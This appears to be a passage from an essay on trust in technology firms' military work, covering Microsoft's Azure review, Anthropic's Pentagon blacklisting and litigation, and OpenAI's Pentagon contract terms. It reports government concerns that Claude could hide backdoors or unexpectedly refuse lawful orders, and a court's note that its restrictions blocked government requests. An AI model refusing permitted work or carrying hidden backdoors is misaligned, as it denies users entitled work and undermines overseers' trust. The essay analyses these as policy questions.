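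Microsoft has a serious argument for refusing to read customers' files. Hospitals, banks and governments store confidential records on Azure, and if Microsoft searched one customer's data after a newspaper story, it could do the same to any of them. Smith presented customer privacy as both a principle and a commercial asset. But the refusal also means Microsoft cannot verify for itself that a secretive customer is obeying the ban on mass surveillance. To be accurate in May, Microsoft should have said that its reviewers had not examined what the ministry stored on Azure.

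Privacy does not fully explain the mistake either, because the second review found its evidence in Microsoft's own records. *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* (2026), from the human rights think tank IHRB, says the first review cleared the company "partly because those who knew most told the least". It adds that executives faced the possibility that staff in Israel had concealed information. Microsoft has not publicly confirmed this. Some employees may also have felt legally unable to speak, since people with an Israeli security clearance can know things they are not allowed to tell managers in Redmond. Microsoft has since promised to review how it oversees clearances in certain countries, but has not said whether they obstructed the first review.

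IHRB also concluded that journalism, not internal criticism or whistle-blowing, prompted Microsoft to act. This distinction is too sharp, because the journalists relied partly on leaked company documents and sources inside Microsoft. That information reached senior managers through a newspaper, which suggests that the company's internal channels work poorly.

### Did the correction help?

Microsoft has since changed those channels. Employees can now report concerns about how the company develops or deploys technology through a portal called Trusted Technology Review, anonymously if they wish. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, published in June 2026, also promised stricter reviews before national security contracts, periodic checks as circumstances change and more guidance for staff. IPJC noted that employees had filed internal ethics reports about US immigration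 authorities' use of Microsoft's cloud, so at least some still thought concerns were worth reporting. Microsoft said it did not believe the authorities were using its cloud for mass surveillance.

Managers faced consequences too, though Microsoft has been vague about them. The head of its Israeli sales office, Alon Haimovich, left in May 2026. Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* linked his departure to an investigation into the office's work with the defence ministry, and reported that Microsoft France had taken over the office. Microsoft's announcement said he was "stepping down" and praised the subsidiary's growth. The Decoder noted that the June summary left out the staff departures.

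The summary also contained less than Microsoft had led people to expect. In August 2025 the company had promised to publish the review's factual findings. Ten months later it reported that these "remain the same" as in September, and added almost no detail. Investor Advocates for Social Justice complained that the summary did not explain the methodology, which is not quite fair, since Microsoft did say what kind of records the investigators used and what they did not open. The group also complained that the promised reforms lacked deadlines, which is mostly right.

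Critics reacted differently to the correction. EFF, a digital rights group, praised Microsoft for responding to evidence and urged Google and Amazon to follow, but said that outsiders "shouldn't have to infer the connection" between the investigation and Haimovich's exit. IPJC took the correction as proof that the company's checks did not work. The Israeli news site ynet (2026) reported that a technician in Italy resigned in mid-2026 over Microsoft's support for Unit 8200. In August, organisers said that the company still had to end its work for the Israeli military, according to KIRO 7's *One year after protest, organizers say Microsoft still needs to cut ties* (2026).

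These people had strong views before the correction, so their reactions are weak evidence about the average employee or customer. The correction probably did more for confidence in Microsoft's willingness to act than in its ability to find misuse unaided. In Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's terms, that would help its reputation for integrity and hurt its reputation for ability. Comparing staff surveys from before May 2025, after the Guardian article, and after the cut-off could test this, especially if the surveys separated employees who supported Israel's campaign from those who opposed it. Microsoft has not published any such comparison.

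Shareholder votes give a partial measure of outside opinion. In December 2025 a proposal for a report on how well Microsoft prevents customers from misusing its technology won more than 26 percent of votes, according to GeekWire. The board had argued that Microsoft's checks already followed international standards and that third parties evaluated them (The National (2025)). JLens, an investment adviser that campaigned against the proposal, called it politically motivated and aimed at Israel. The result therefore reflects opinions about the war as well as about Microsoft's checks. Shareholders are due to vote on a similar proposal on 8 December 2026. Its sponsors hold more than $300 million in shares, up from $80 million a year earlier, but still only about 0.01 percent of the company.

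## Anthropic: military work with two stated limits

Unlike Microsoft, which learned from a newspaper how the Israeli military was using its cloud, Anthropic tried to settle in advance how military customers could use its technology. It wrote two limits into its terms for them, and in 2026 it lost the Pentagon's business because it would not remove those limits. The company never objected to military work as such, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued for it forcefully. The case therefore shows how people judge a supplier that wants a contract but refuses one of its conditions.

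### Anthropic's argument for defence work

In November 2024 Anthropic partnered with Palantir and Amazon Web Services to offer Claude to American intelligence and defence agencies. By March 2025 the military was using Claude Gov, a version for national security work that Anthropic announced publicly in June. The Pentagon's security agency gave the company a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, according to the undisputed facts in Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

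Amodei relied mainly on the argument about rival states. He wrote of the "existential importance" of using AI to defend democracies and defeat their "autocratic adversaries", and pointed out that Anthropic had been the first leading AI company on the government's classified networks. Anthropic took a similar position on trade. The newsletter writer mayaakim noted in *Same Stance, Different Dance* that the company spent more than $1 million in one quarter lobbying on AI export controls, and that Amodei called the decision to let Nvidia sell chips to China "crazy". This consistency suggests that he meant what he said about rival states, although tighter controls also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

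Anthropic relaxed its usage policy to win military work. By January 2026, the terms for Pentagon customers allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. They had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system selects and attacks targets without a person deciding.

Both limits are narrower than they may sound. The first protects only Americans, and Amodei supported lawful intelligence work against foreigners. The second was a judgment about current technology. Amodei said fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, and he offered to work with the Pentagon on research to make them reliable enough.

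That offer was also a form of the influence argument, since a company inside the system could help decide when such weapons were ready. For about two years, the limits were in the terms and, outside the later negotiations, Anthropic's government customers had only praise for Claude. That record doesn't show that Anthropic had changed anyone's conduct, although it made the argument look sound at the time. Judge Lin found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the limits, and a customer can easily accept a ban on something it has no plans to do.

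### From a contract term to a blacklist

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing Claude's use on GenAI.mil, the department's platform for commercial AI. The department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept a clause allowing any lawful use. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the two limits.

From 4 December, Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged arguments and draft wording by email. Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, he argued that existing law was not written with AI in mind, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. Better models could remove the first objection, which is technical, but the surveillance objection is largely political, because AI that was better at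 surveillance would make the problem worse. Amodei also offered several times to help the military move to another supplier.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. According to an account the government did not dispute, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said no vendor would hold a veto over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions.

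Amodei refused on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" accept the demand. He also called the two threats contradictory, because one implied that the company was a danger to national security and the other that Claude was essential to it.

President Trump responded the next afternoon, about an hour before the deadline, by calling Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and ordering every federal agency to stop using its technology. The military and some others had six months to phase it out. Hegseth then accused the company of "arrogance and betrayal" and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with it. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract: "I think we are very close here." Anthropic received the designation letter the same day.

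The Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude for either of the disputed purposes, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. If so, the dispute was about who would have the final say over Claude's use, rather than about anything the military planned to do. The Pentagon had reason to worry that accepting two limits would set a precedent for a third, and Anthropic had reason to worry that a government that promised to obey the law could later change the law or its interpretation of it.

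### The Pentagon's case

Michael gave the department's reasoning in a four-page memo dated 2 March. He described Claude as a black box that could contain "hidden biases or backdoors" and whose behaviour could drift as Anthropic introduced new data. He warned that Anthropic could try to disable or alter the model during a military operation, and wrote that the company had asked for a role in approving operational decisions. In a later declaration, he said Anthropic's leaders had told the department at a meeting on 4 December that it would have to call them in real time for an exception to a red line. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of the company's technology during active operations.

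Even an officer who does not suspect Anthropic of sabotage needs to know that a tool will work before building a plan around it. The boundaries of "mass" surveillance and "autonomous" warfare are uncertain, and a dispute about them could arise when there is no time to settle it. Claude might also refuse a lawful order in a situation that neither side had foreseen, because Anthropic trains it to weigh harms and follow a written constitution of values. The D.C. Circuit noted in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) that the company's restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked.

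The department also made the elected-government argument. Hegseth said that the president and the American people, "not unelected tech executives", would decide the fate of the armed forces. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief for the government, accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), he argued that a supplier creates operational uncertainty when it keeps control over lawful uses of a system the military depends on. A Lawfare analysis doubted that the designation was legal but accepted that Claude posed "some concerning vendor reliability issues".

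Much of the government's technical case failed during the lawsuit. Anthropic could not disable Claude during an operation, because it had no access to models the military had deployed. A deployed model also doesn't change by itself. Anthropic has to train a new one to replace it, and the department and its cloud providers test each new model before approving it. By August the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box AI model. The one refusal its lawyers cited repeatedly happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude.

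The incident during operations was also less clear than the memo implied. An unnamed executive had commented to a software vendor, and Michael did not identify any step Anthropic took to stop the use. Before the designation, Amodei told the department that the company had no objection. Still, the episode complicates his public statement that Anthropic had "never raised objections to particular military operations". The executive may have been asking only whether Claude could do the job, but the government's papers do not make this clear.

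Two of the Pentagon's concerns are harder to dismiss. Having to call a company for permission would work poorly in combat, even if Anthropic meant the offer as a concession. Testing also cannot rule out every unexpected refusal, and Parnas made a similar argument about missile-defence software. But this second concern applies to every supplier's model, so it is a better reason to keep a backup than to blacklist one company.

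### The California case

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two different laws, and each led to its own lawsuit. Anthropic filed both on 9 March 2026.

The California case concerned a law Congress wrote in 2010 to protect the military's most sensitive computer systems from sabotage or other subversion by "an adversary." The case also covered Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Anthropic’s Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility* considered the order so broad that it could only be an attempt to destroy the company.

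Judge Lin temporarily blocked all three measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had illegally punished the company for its speech. Michael's memo cited Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason the risk had grown. Government lawyers replied that the department would have assessed the risk the same way if Anthropic had refused privately. Lin rejected this argument because the same limits had been in force for two years without anyone calling them a security risk, and officials raised the label only after the dispute became public.

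She also held that the government should have heard Anthropic before punishing it, and that the company did not fit the legal definition. Her ruling left the Pentagon "free to select the AI vendor of its choice", so the elected-government argument still applies to the military's own purchases.

### The Washington case

The other designation came under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Companies challenge such decisions directly in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, so Anthropic's victory in California did not lift this one. The 2018 definition is broader because it covers sabotage by "any person", not only an adversary, and anyone who might "otherwise manipulate" a product to disrupt its use.

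On 8 April a three-judge panel refused to suspend the designation while the case continued. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with the military's choice of AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

On 25 September the same panel ruled for the government by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that the department had "ample support" for seeing a risk. He cited the restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude, the tasks those restrictions had blocked and the dispute over the overseas operation. He described the "deeply sobering prospect" of models shutting down unexpectedly and causing operations to fail (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026), and left it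 to the president and the secretary to balance that danger against the others.

Katsas also rejected the retaliation claim. In his view, the department excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term that the department considered essential, not for supporting AI regulation. The majority found that the department had notified Anthropic promptly and given it a fair chance to respond. In its appeal brief, Anthropic (2026) said it had received the letter on 4 March but the determination only on 19 March.

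Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the hearing in May, she had called the department's conduct "spectacular overreach" (Whitford, 2026, *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or ‘spectacular overreach’*). According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, her dissent depended on whether Anthropic met the Act's definition of a supply-chain risk, and her vote implies that she thought it did not.

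The disagreement matters to every AI supplier. If "otherwise manipulate" means secret tampering, like the sabotage and malicious functions listed before it, it doesn't cover a company that openly states and negotiates its limits. If it means any design choice that could stop a product from doing what an official wants, it could cover almost any model trained to refuse some requests. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticised the court for relying on a dictionary at key points when Congress's own words described different threats.

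On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) wrote on 20 November that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. At the start of December, Anthropic had a ruling that one designation was unlawful, but the other remained in force. The Pentagon had said in September that it no longer used the company's products. It had also removed them from Palantir's Maven Smart System, which grew out of the project Google left in 2019.

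### What the refusal cost

The dispute ended an agreement worth up to $200 million, but the designation put far more revenue at risk. Anthropic told the California court that the full set of measures could cut its defence-related revenue by 50 to 100 percent and its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". One partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. More than 100 business customers wrote to ask how the measures would affect them.

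Anthropic made these estimates when it had to prove serious harm to win an injunction. On 5 March, Amodei (2026) publicly reassured customers in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the vast majority of them were unaffected, because the designation covered only Claude's use as a direct part of Pentagon contracts. The estimates and the reassurance can both be true, since the letter was much narrower than Hegseth's public order and frightened customers may leave even when the law doesn't require it. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*.

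Investors reacted differently to the dispute. 1789 Capital, a firm associated with Donald Trump Jr., abandoned an investment worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Others, including the Omidyar Network and the Nathan Cummings Foundation, joined a court brief supporting Anthropic. In November 2026 the company still completed the largest initial public offering on record, according to the Associated Press. The dispute did not shut Anthropic out of the capital markets, but the offering does not show whether investors admired the refusal, ignored it or paid less because of it.

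Other parts of the government still dealt with Anthropic. In April, news reports said that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun deploying Mythos, a new Anthropic model with uses in cybersecurity, and Amodei met senior White House officials to discuss working together on it. Judge Lin noted that the government had not explained why it would work with a company it considered an intolerable security risk.

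### Who took Anthropic's side

Hours after Anthropic sued, more than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, filed an amicus brief, a statement to the court from people outside the case. *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026) reports that they signed in a personal capacity and warned that punishing Anthropic would damage American competitiveness in AI and "chill" professional debate about the technology's risks. Separately, nearly 900 Google and OpenAI employees signed an open letter asking their leaders to refuse to supply AI for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous lethal targeting.

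The letter is better evidence than the brief that signers supported the two limits, because someone can oppose the government's punishment of a company without agreeing with the company. Neither document shows that the signers trusted Anthropic more than their own employers. Dean and his colleagues had a professional interest in preventing the government from punishing Google or OpenAI in the same way.

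Consumers reacted within days. Claude became the most downloaded app in the United States for the first time, and American uninstalls of ChatGPT rose 295 percent above their usual level. Many people were apparently choosing between the two companies after OpenAI made its own agreement with the Pentagon, so the figures combine approval of Anthropic with anger at OpenAI. Publicity alone could also have raised Claude's ranking. The singer Katy Perry, for example, showed her new subscription to more than 85 million followers. A week of downloads is weak evidence of whether these users would believe Anthropic about anything else.

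There is less evidence on recruitment and retention, and one well-known case points the other way. Yao Shunyu, a researcher who had worked on Claude, left for Google DeepMind in 2025, before the dispute with the Pentagon became public. Yao attributed roughly 40 percent of the decision to Anthropic's anti-China stance, and believed most employees disagreed with the company's language even though it had become official policy.

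Yao's estimate of his own motives can't show how many others felt the same way, and he may have been wrong about his colleagues. But his complaint was about how Anthropic described China, so a justification meant to win support for defence work can also drive staff away. Researchers with ties to China may be particularly likely to hear the argument about rivalry with China as a judgment on people like them.

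### The leaked memo

On 27 February, hours after the break with the Pentagon, Amodei wrote to his staff in much harsher terms than he had used in public. In the memo, which The Information published on 4 March, he called the protections in OpenAI's agreement "safety theater" and described much of what OpenAI and the Pentagon were saying as "straight up lies". He also wrote that the administration disliked Anthropic because it had supported AI regulation, had kept to its red lines and had not given Trump "dictator-style praise".

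Amodei apologised for the tone the day after publication. He said he now saw things differently, and that Anthropic and the department had more in common than divided them. He also offered to keep supplying the military at a nominal price so troops would not lose a tool they depended on.

Hegseth had signed the designation the day before the memo leaked, so the memo did not cause it. The memo may have damaged trust among people who had admired Anthropic for its restraint, especially at OpenAI, where employees were circulating the open letter on Anthropic's behalf. Yet staff who had heard the blunt version first had some reason to believe that Amodei was telling them what he thought. The apology was harder for them to interpret, because it addressed the memo's tone and left unclear which accusations still stood. The charge of lying, in particular, was a factual claim, and a change of mood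 could not settle whether it was true.

The memo also gave political loyalty as an explanation for the rupture, whereas his public statement had described a disagreement about safety and democratic values. The two accounts are compatible, and Lin later found that the government had retaliated against the company for its speech. But the memo could also support a reader's suspicion that Anthropic was opposing a president it disliked.

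### The Minab school strike

In June 2026 Bloomberg asked Amodei about Claude's reported role in American targeting systems. He said Anthropic did not know whether the military had used Claude in connection with the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, but that such use would not have violated the company's red lines. Amnesty International described the attack as an unlawful American strike that killed 156 people, 120 of them children. Human Rights Watch called for a war crimes investigation.

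Amodei's answer was consistent with what Anthropic had told the courts. The limit on autonomous weapons did not apply if an officer chose the target with Claude's help, however many civilians died. He could have cited his lack of knowledge to avoid the question, but to his credit, he answered the hypothetical part.

The answer must have shocked people who had understood the red lines as a promise that Claude would not contribute to atrocities. Anthropic had never promised that, but phrases such as "red line" and "good conscience" encourage people to infer a broader commitment than the contract contained, and the company benefited when they did. An employee who joined because of the refusal in February might reasonably have felt misled in June, even though the two limits had not changed.

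### How far the trust should extend

People have good reason to believe that Anthropic meant these two limits, at least in the conditions of 2026. By 26 February, Amodei knew that refusing could bring a government blacklist as well as the loss of a contract, and he refused anyway. A company that had written the limits only for publicity would probably have found a way to sign.

Anthropic's reasons for keeping the limits are less clear. The company said in court that giving them up "would erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". In a newsletter essay, mayaakim suggested that legal risk was a more practical motive, noting that telephone companies faced more than 50 lawsuits for giving customer data to the National Security Agency after 2001. Amodei may also have expected the refusal to please recruits and customers. A company acting on principle would probably keep the limits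 even after these advantages disappeared, while one worried about lawsuits might drop them as soon as Congress offered immunity.

The refusal is even weaker evidence that Anthropic will keep other kinds of promises. The two limits were short and public, and the Pentagon had every reason to announce it if Anthropic gave in. Anthropic's safety framework, by contrast, is its own document, which it can revise without a customer's consent and has revised, so it can break promises of that sort quietly and gradually. Resisting Hegseth in public also required no skill at finding dangerous behaviour in a new model, so in Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's terms it is evidence of integrity but not of ability.

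Even the effect on trust in Anthropic's integrity depends on whether the observer accepts the principle. Critics such as Palmer Luckey, founder of the defence company Anduril, saw an executive trying to overrule elected leaders. To them, Anthropic's willingness to lose billions for such a principle would make it a more worrying supplier, because it suggests the company would do the same again.

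## OpenAI: the February 2026 agreement and its revision

OpenAI announced an agreement to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks on the evening of 27 February 2026, hours after the government broke with Anthropic. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement included the same two limits for which Anthropic had just lost the Pentagon's business. The contract language that OpenAI published the next day was much weaker than he had described. Employees, customers and outside lawyers objected, and by 2 March the company had negotiated new wording on surveillance.

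### From a ban to "all lawful uses"

Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy prohibited "military and warfare" uses. The company then deleted the phrase without announcing it, but kept a ban on developing or using weapons. It said it wanted rules that were easier to remember and apply, and that some national security work fitted its mission. The Washington Times (2024) reported that, amid confusion about whether the company's projects broke its own rules, OpenAI rewrote them so that its work with the Defense Department could proceed. Both explanations may be true, but employees would have learned only from the second that OpenAI already had a customer waiting.

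According to TechRadar, several employees later said that even under the old ban, in 2023, the Pentagon had used OpenAI's models through Microsoft, which had a licence to the technology. The new ban was narrow. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology at Lancaster University, said it left room for military work "as long as the application doesn't directly involve weapons development narrowly defined", in comments republished by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

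In December 2024 OpenAI announced a partnership with the defence firm Anduril to improve systems that defend against drones. OpenAI used the limited-use argument, saying the work was defensive and would protect American troops. The Washington Post reported that some employees asked in internal discussions how OpenAI could stop the military from using the same technology against crewed aircraft. Their question was reasonable, because software that helps track drones may also help track planes with people on board.

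By early 2026 the Pentagon wanted ChatGPT available for "all lawful uses" on GenAI.mil, its platform for commercial AI. *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that OpenAI spent months considering whether employees would accept this. OpenAI announced the deployment on 9 February. Managers evidently cared what staff thought, but they accepted the any-lawful-use clause on one Pentagon system more than two weeks before Anthropic refused it.

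### What OpenAI promised

Altman told employees at a meeting on the afternoon of 27 February that a classified deal was emerging. *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Pentagon* (Goldman, 2026) describes the meeting, based on a summary of it and an account from a person who was there. Altman reportedly said that the government would let OpenAI build its own "safety stack" and would not force the company to make a model do a task it had refused. He also said the government was willing to put OpenAI's red lines in the contract. Other speakers said that foreign surveillance had been the hardest issue for the company's leaders, who seemed to accept that intelligence officers could not do their jobs without it.

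In a memo quoted in Axios' *OpenAI reaches agreement with Pentagon to use AI models* (2026), Altman wrote that he wanted to do "the right thing, not the easy thing that looks strong but is disingenuous".

OpenAI published its fuller account on 28 February. It listed three red lines: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions, such as "social credit" systems. Several layers of protection, including the contract, were supposed to enforce them. The models would run only in the cloud, behind OpenAI's own filters, and not on "edge devices", which include computers aboard aircraft and drones. Engineers with security clearances would help the government use the system, and cleared safety researchers would be "in the loop".

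OpenAI justified signing with a version of the rival argument, that the military needs strong AI because potential adversaries are adopting it. It also said it wanted to calm the conflict between the Pentagon and the AI companies, and had asked the department to offer every company the same terms. Altman accepted that events would test this second reason, writing that "we will look like geniuses" if the deal led to de-escalation. The deal did not ease the most serious conflict, as Hegseth signed Anthropic's designation as a supply-chain risk four days later. But in May the Pentagon reached classified-network agreements with OpenAI and six other companies, according to DW.

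OpenAI also claimed that its agreement had "more guardrails than any previous agreement for classified AI deployments, including Anthropic's". Katrina Mulligan, who led OpenAI's national security partnerships, said that Anthropic's classified models ran with reduced or removed safeguards, which left usage policies as the main protection. She wrote that such policies "on their own, are not a guarantee of anything", which is a fair point, and OpenAI did describe a means of enforcement. But the number of guardrails is a poor measure of their strength, and the prohibitions OpenAI published were conditional, whereas Anthropic's terms had prohibited two uses outright.

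### What the February clauses required

Jeremy Lewin, a senior State Department official, explained why the Pentagon had accepted terms from OpenAI that it seemed to have refused from Anthropic. He wrote that OpenAI's contract "references certain existing legal authorities" and includes agreed safety mechanisms, and that Anthropic had rejected the same compromise (Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department* quotes the post). The two paragraphs that OpenAI published fit his description.

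They begin by permitting the department to use the system "for all lawful purposes", consistent with the law, operational requirements and "well-established safety and oversight protocols". The protocols might restrict the military further, but OpenAI did not publish them or any rule about who interprets them.

The next sentence prohibits using the system to direct autonomous weapons independently, but only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". OpenAI's red line had no such condition. The relevant policy is DoD Directive 3000.09, whose standard is "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use*, a guest post by anonymous readers who consulted a national security lawyer, noted that the government calls "appropriate" a flexible term that can mean different things for different weapons. If the department decides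 that a weapon needs no human control, this sentence does not prohibit the system from directing it independently.

The ban on other high-stakes decisions has the same condition. It covers only decisions that already require human approval "under the same authorities", so it would not stop an automated scoring system if no rule required that approval.

A sentence requiring rigorous verification and testing of AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems may add slightly more. It cites the version of the directive dated 25 January 2023. Mulligan argued that naming laws and policies in the contract protects OpenAI if the government later changes them. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal* that Charles Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI partly disagreed. Bullock thought the contract seemed to hold the department to existing interpretations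 of surveillance law but did not oblige it to keep its current weapons policy forever.

The wording only partly supports Mulligan's argument. The testing requirement includes the date, but the sentence on human control refers only to "Department policy", without a date. The years in the National Security Act of 1947 and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 are part of the laws' names, and Congress can amend both. According to *All Lawful Use*, a lawyer consulted for the paper was very sceptical that the permitted uses would stay the same if the law changed.

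For intelligence work, the contract requires the department to handle private information in line with the Fourth Amendment, the two Acts, a presidential order and the department's own directives, all of which it already had to obey. A final sentence also restates existing law by ruling out domestic law enforcement except where the Posse Comitatus Act, which limits the use of troops as police, and other laws allow it.

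The clause closest to a surveillance ban forbids "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information as consistent with these authorities". It does not rule out monitoring under some constraint. It also covers only private information, which may not include the large amount of personal data the government can buy on the open market.

Repeating the law in a contract has some value because it makes an illegal use a breach, which would let OpenAI terminate the agreement. But OpenAI would first have to learn of the use and persuade someone that it was illegal. The February clauses therefore gave the company another remedy but added few, if any, clear limits on what the military could do.

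### The protections OpenAI did not publish

Filters could go further than the law, because they can block lawful requests. *All Lawful Use* concludes that they are the only one of OpenAI's protections that might work, and calls it strange that the company had not published the clause guaranteeing them. That clause would also have to fit with the permission for "all lawful purposes". Filters that block only illegal uses do not extend the red lines beyond the law. If they block lawful uses too, the Pentagon has agreed to let OpenAI refuse such uses after insisting that no supplier could.

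Boaz Barak, who works on AI safety at OpenAI, discussed what filters can do in a personal essay (Windows on Theory's *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (2026)). He imagined a tax agency staffed by AI whose leaders order audits of their political enemies. Each AI agent might behave well and still lack the information that its target was picked for political reasons. A filter that checks only one request at a time would have the same problem. Barak replied that mass surveillance is so large in scale that a filter need not be perfect to prevent it. That is plausible if the system can recognise a pattern across many requests, but less so if officials can split the work into requests that look ordinary.

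OpenAI argued that cloud-only deployment would rule out fully autonomous weapons, since these need a model on the device. *All Lawful Use* replied that software in the cloud could steer a weapon remotely, as a human pilot steers a drone. Barak agreed with his employer that the limit would probably rule out such weapons, because a main attraction of autonomous drones is that they keep working when an enemy jams their communications. But he thought that using OpenAI's models to power killer drones had never been a real possibility under this deal. If he was right, the Pentagon gave up very little by agreeing to the limit. He thought the models might eventually help people select targets, which OpenAI's red lines do not forbid.

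The contract papers that The Intercept obtained in September confirm one layer, the OpenAI engineers who would work alongside the military. Their stated task is to help government employees install and use the system, which is different from monitoring them. A section headed "System Oversight" may give OpenAI that role, but officials redacted all of it.

### The March wording

Altman approached Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, to rework the contract, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Pentagon add more surveillance protections to AI deal* (2026). OpenAI published the revised wording on 2 March. Under the first new sentence, and consistent with applicable laws, no one may "intentionally" use the system to spy on Americans at home. The second records the department's understanding that this restriction prohibits deliberate tracking or monitoring, including through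 "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information".

The second sentence is the most important change. Much large-scale analysis of purchased data is legal or, according to Fortune (2026), legally murky. Axios noted that the February text would have left location records, browsing histories and financial information from data brokers available to the department. No published February clause clearly forbade a use that the law often allows, but the new sentence appears to do so. It is also broader than OpenAI's red line in one respect, because it covers domestic surveillance generally, not just "mass" surveillance.

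Critics focused on the words "intentionally" and "deliberate". American agencies that collect foreigners' communications in bulk also pick up Americans' messages, and they call this incidental collection. In 2013 the director of national intelligence told the Senate that the National Security Agency (NSA) did "not wittingly" collect data on millions of Americans. Documents leaked a few months later showed that it routinely did so. In The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026), a former Pentagon official who had worked on military AI called "intentional" a "get out of jail free card".

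That may go too far, because an analyst who uses a model to analyze a purchased database of Americans' movements is acting deliberately in any ordinary sense. The loophole is more serious when Americans' data is mixed with foreigners' data, or when the department does not consider its activity "surveillance". Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, doubted that the department would apply the word to compiling dossiers on citizens from federal and commercial databases. Carson co-founded a political group partly funded by Anthropic, but his objection is still sound because OpenAI published no definition of "surveillance".

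OpenAI also announced that the department's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use its services without a new agreement. It said the department had "affirmed" this but did not quote a contract clause. Alan Rozenshtein, a former national security lawyer at the Justice Department, said that a real restriction would be in the contract. Even if the contract did include one, it may not have covered every unit that does similar work. Poulson, in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed*, found that OpenAI had a separate $3.5 million contract with Cyber Command at the time of the 2 March announcement. This does not contradict OpenAI's statement, because Cyber Command is a combatant command and not an intelligence agency. But the same officer has led both Cyber Command and the NSA, and readers reassured by the NSA's exclusion would probably have wanted to know about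 the contract.

The published amendment did not change the clauses on weapons or high-stakes decisions. When Axios reported the new wording, the two sides had agreed on it but had not formally signed it. In September a spokesperson, Nate Evans, told The Intercept that all three restrictions were "reflected in our signed agreement". OpenAI has not published the signed text.

One of the company's explanations was false. Someone on X asked Mulligan whether the contract would let the Pentagon obtain or analyse commercially available data at scale, and she answered, "The Pentagon has no legal authority to do this." The Intercept pointed to a declassified 2022 report from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence that described the department collecting such data. Senator Ron Wyden had also shown in 2021 that the Defense Intelligence Agency bought Americans' location records without a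 warrant. Mulligan may have made an honest mistake in a hurried exchange, and she acknowledged elsewhere that OpenAI could not stop an agency from buying datasets. But she was speaking for the company, which then had to fix the contract on this point.

### What employees said

Altman admitted on 28 February that the deal "was definitely rushed, and the optics don't look good". Two days later he told employees that OpenAI should not have hurried to announce it on the Friday, and that "it just looked opportunistic and sloppy". He regretted the haste and the appearance but did not say that the terms were wrong. EFF overstated this when it wrote that he had conceded the agreement *was* opportunistic and sloppy.

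Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher who works on keeping powerful models in line with human intentions, was harsher. He criticised his employer on X for accepting "all lawful purposes" and then adding "window dressing" to suggest further limits. That phrase seems accurate for the weapons clause and was a fair description of the original surveillance clause, but it fits the March wording on purchased data less well.

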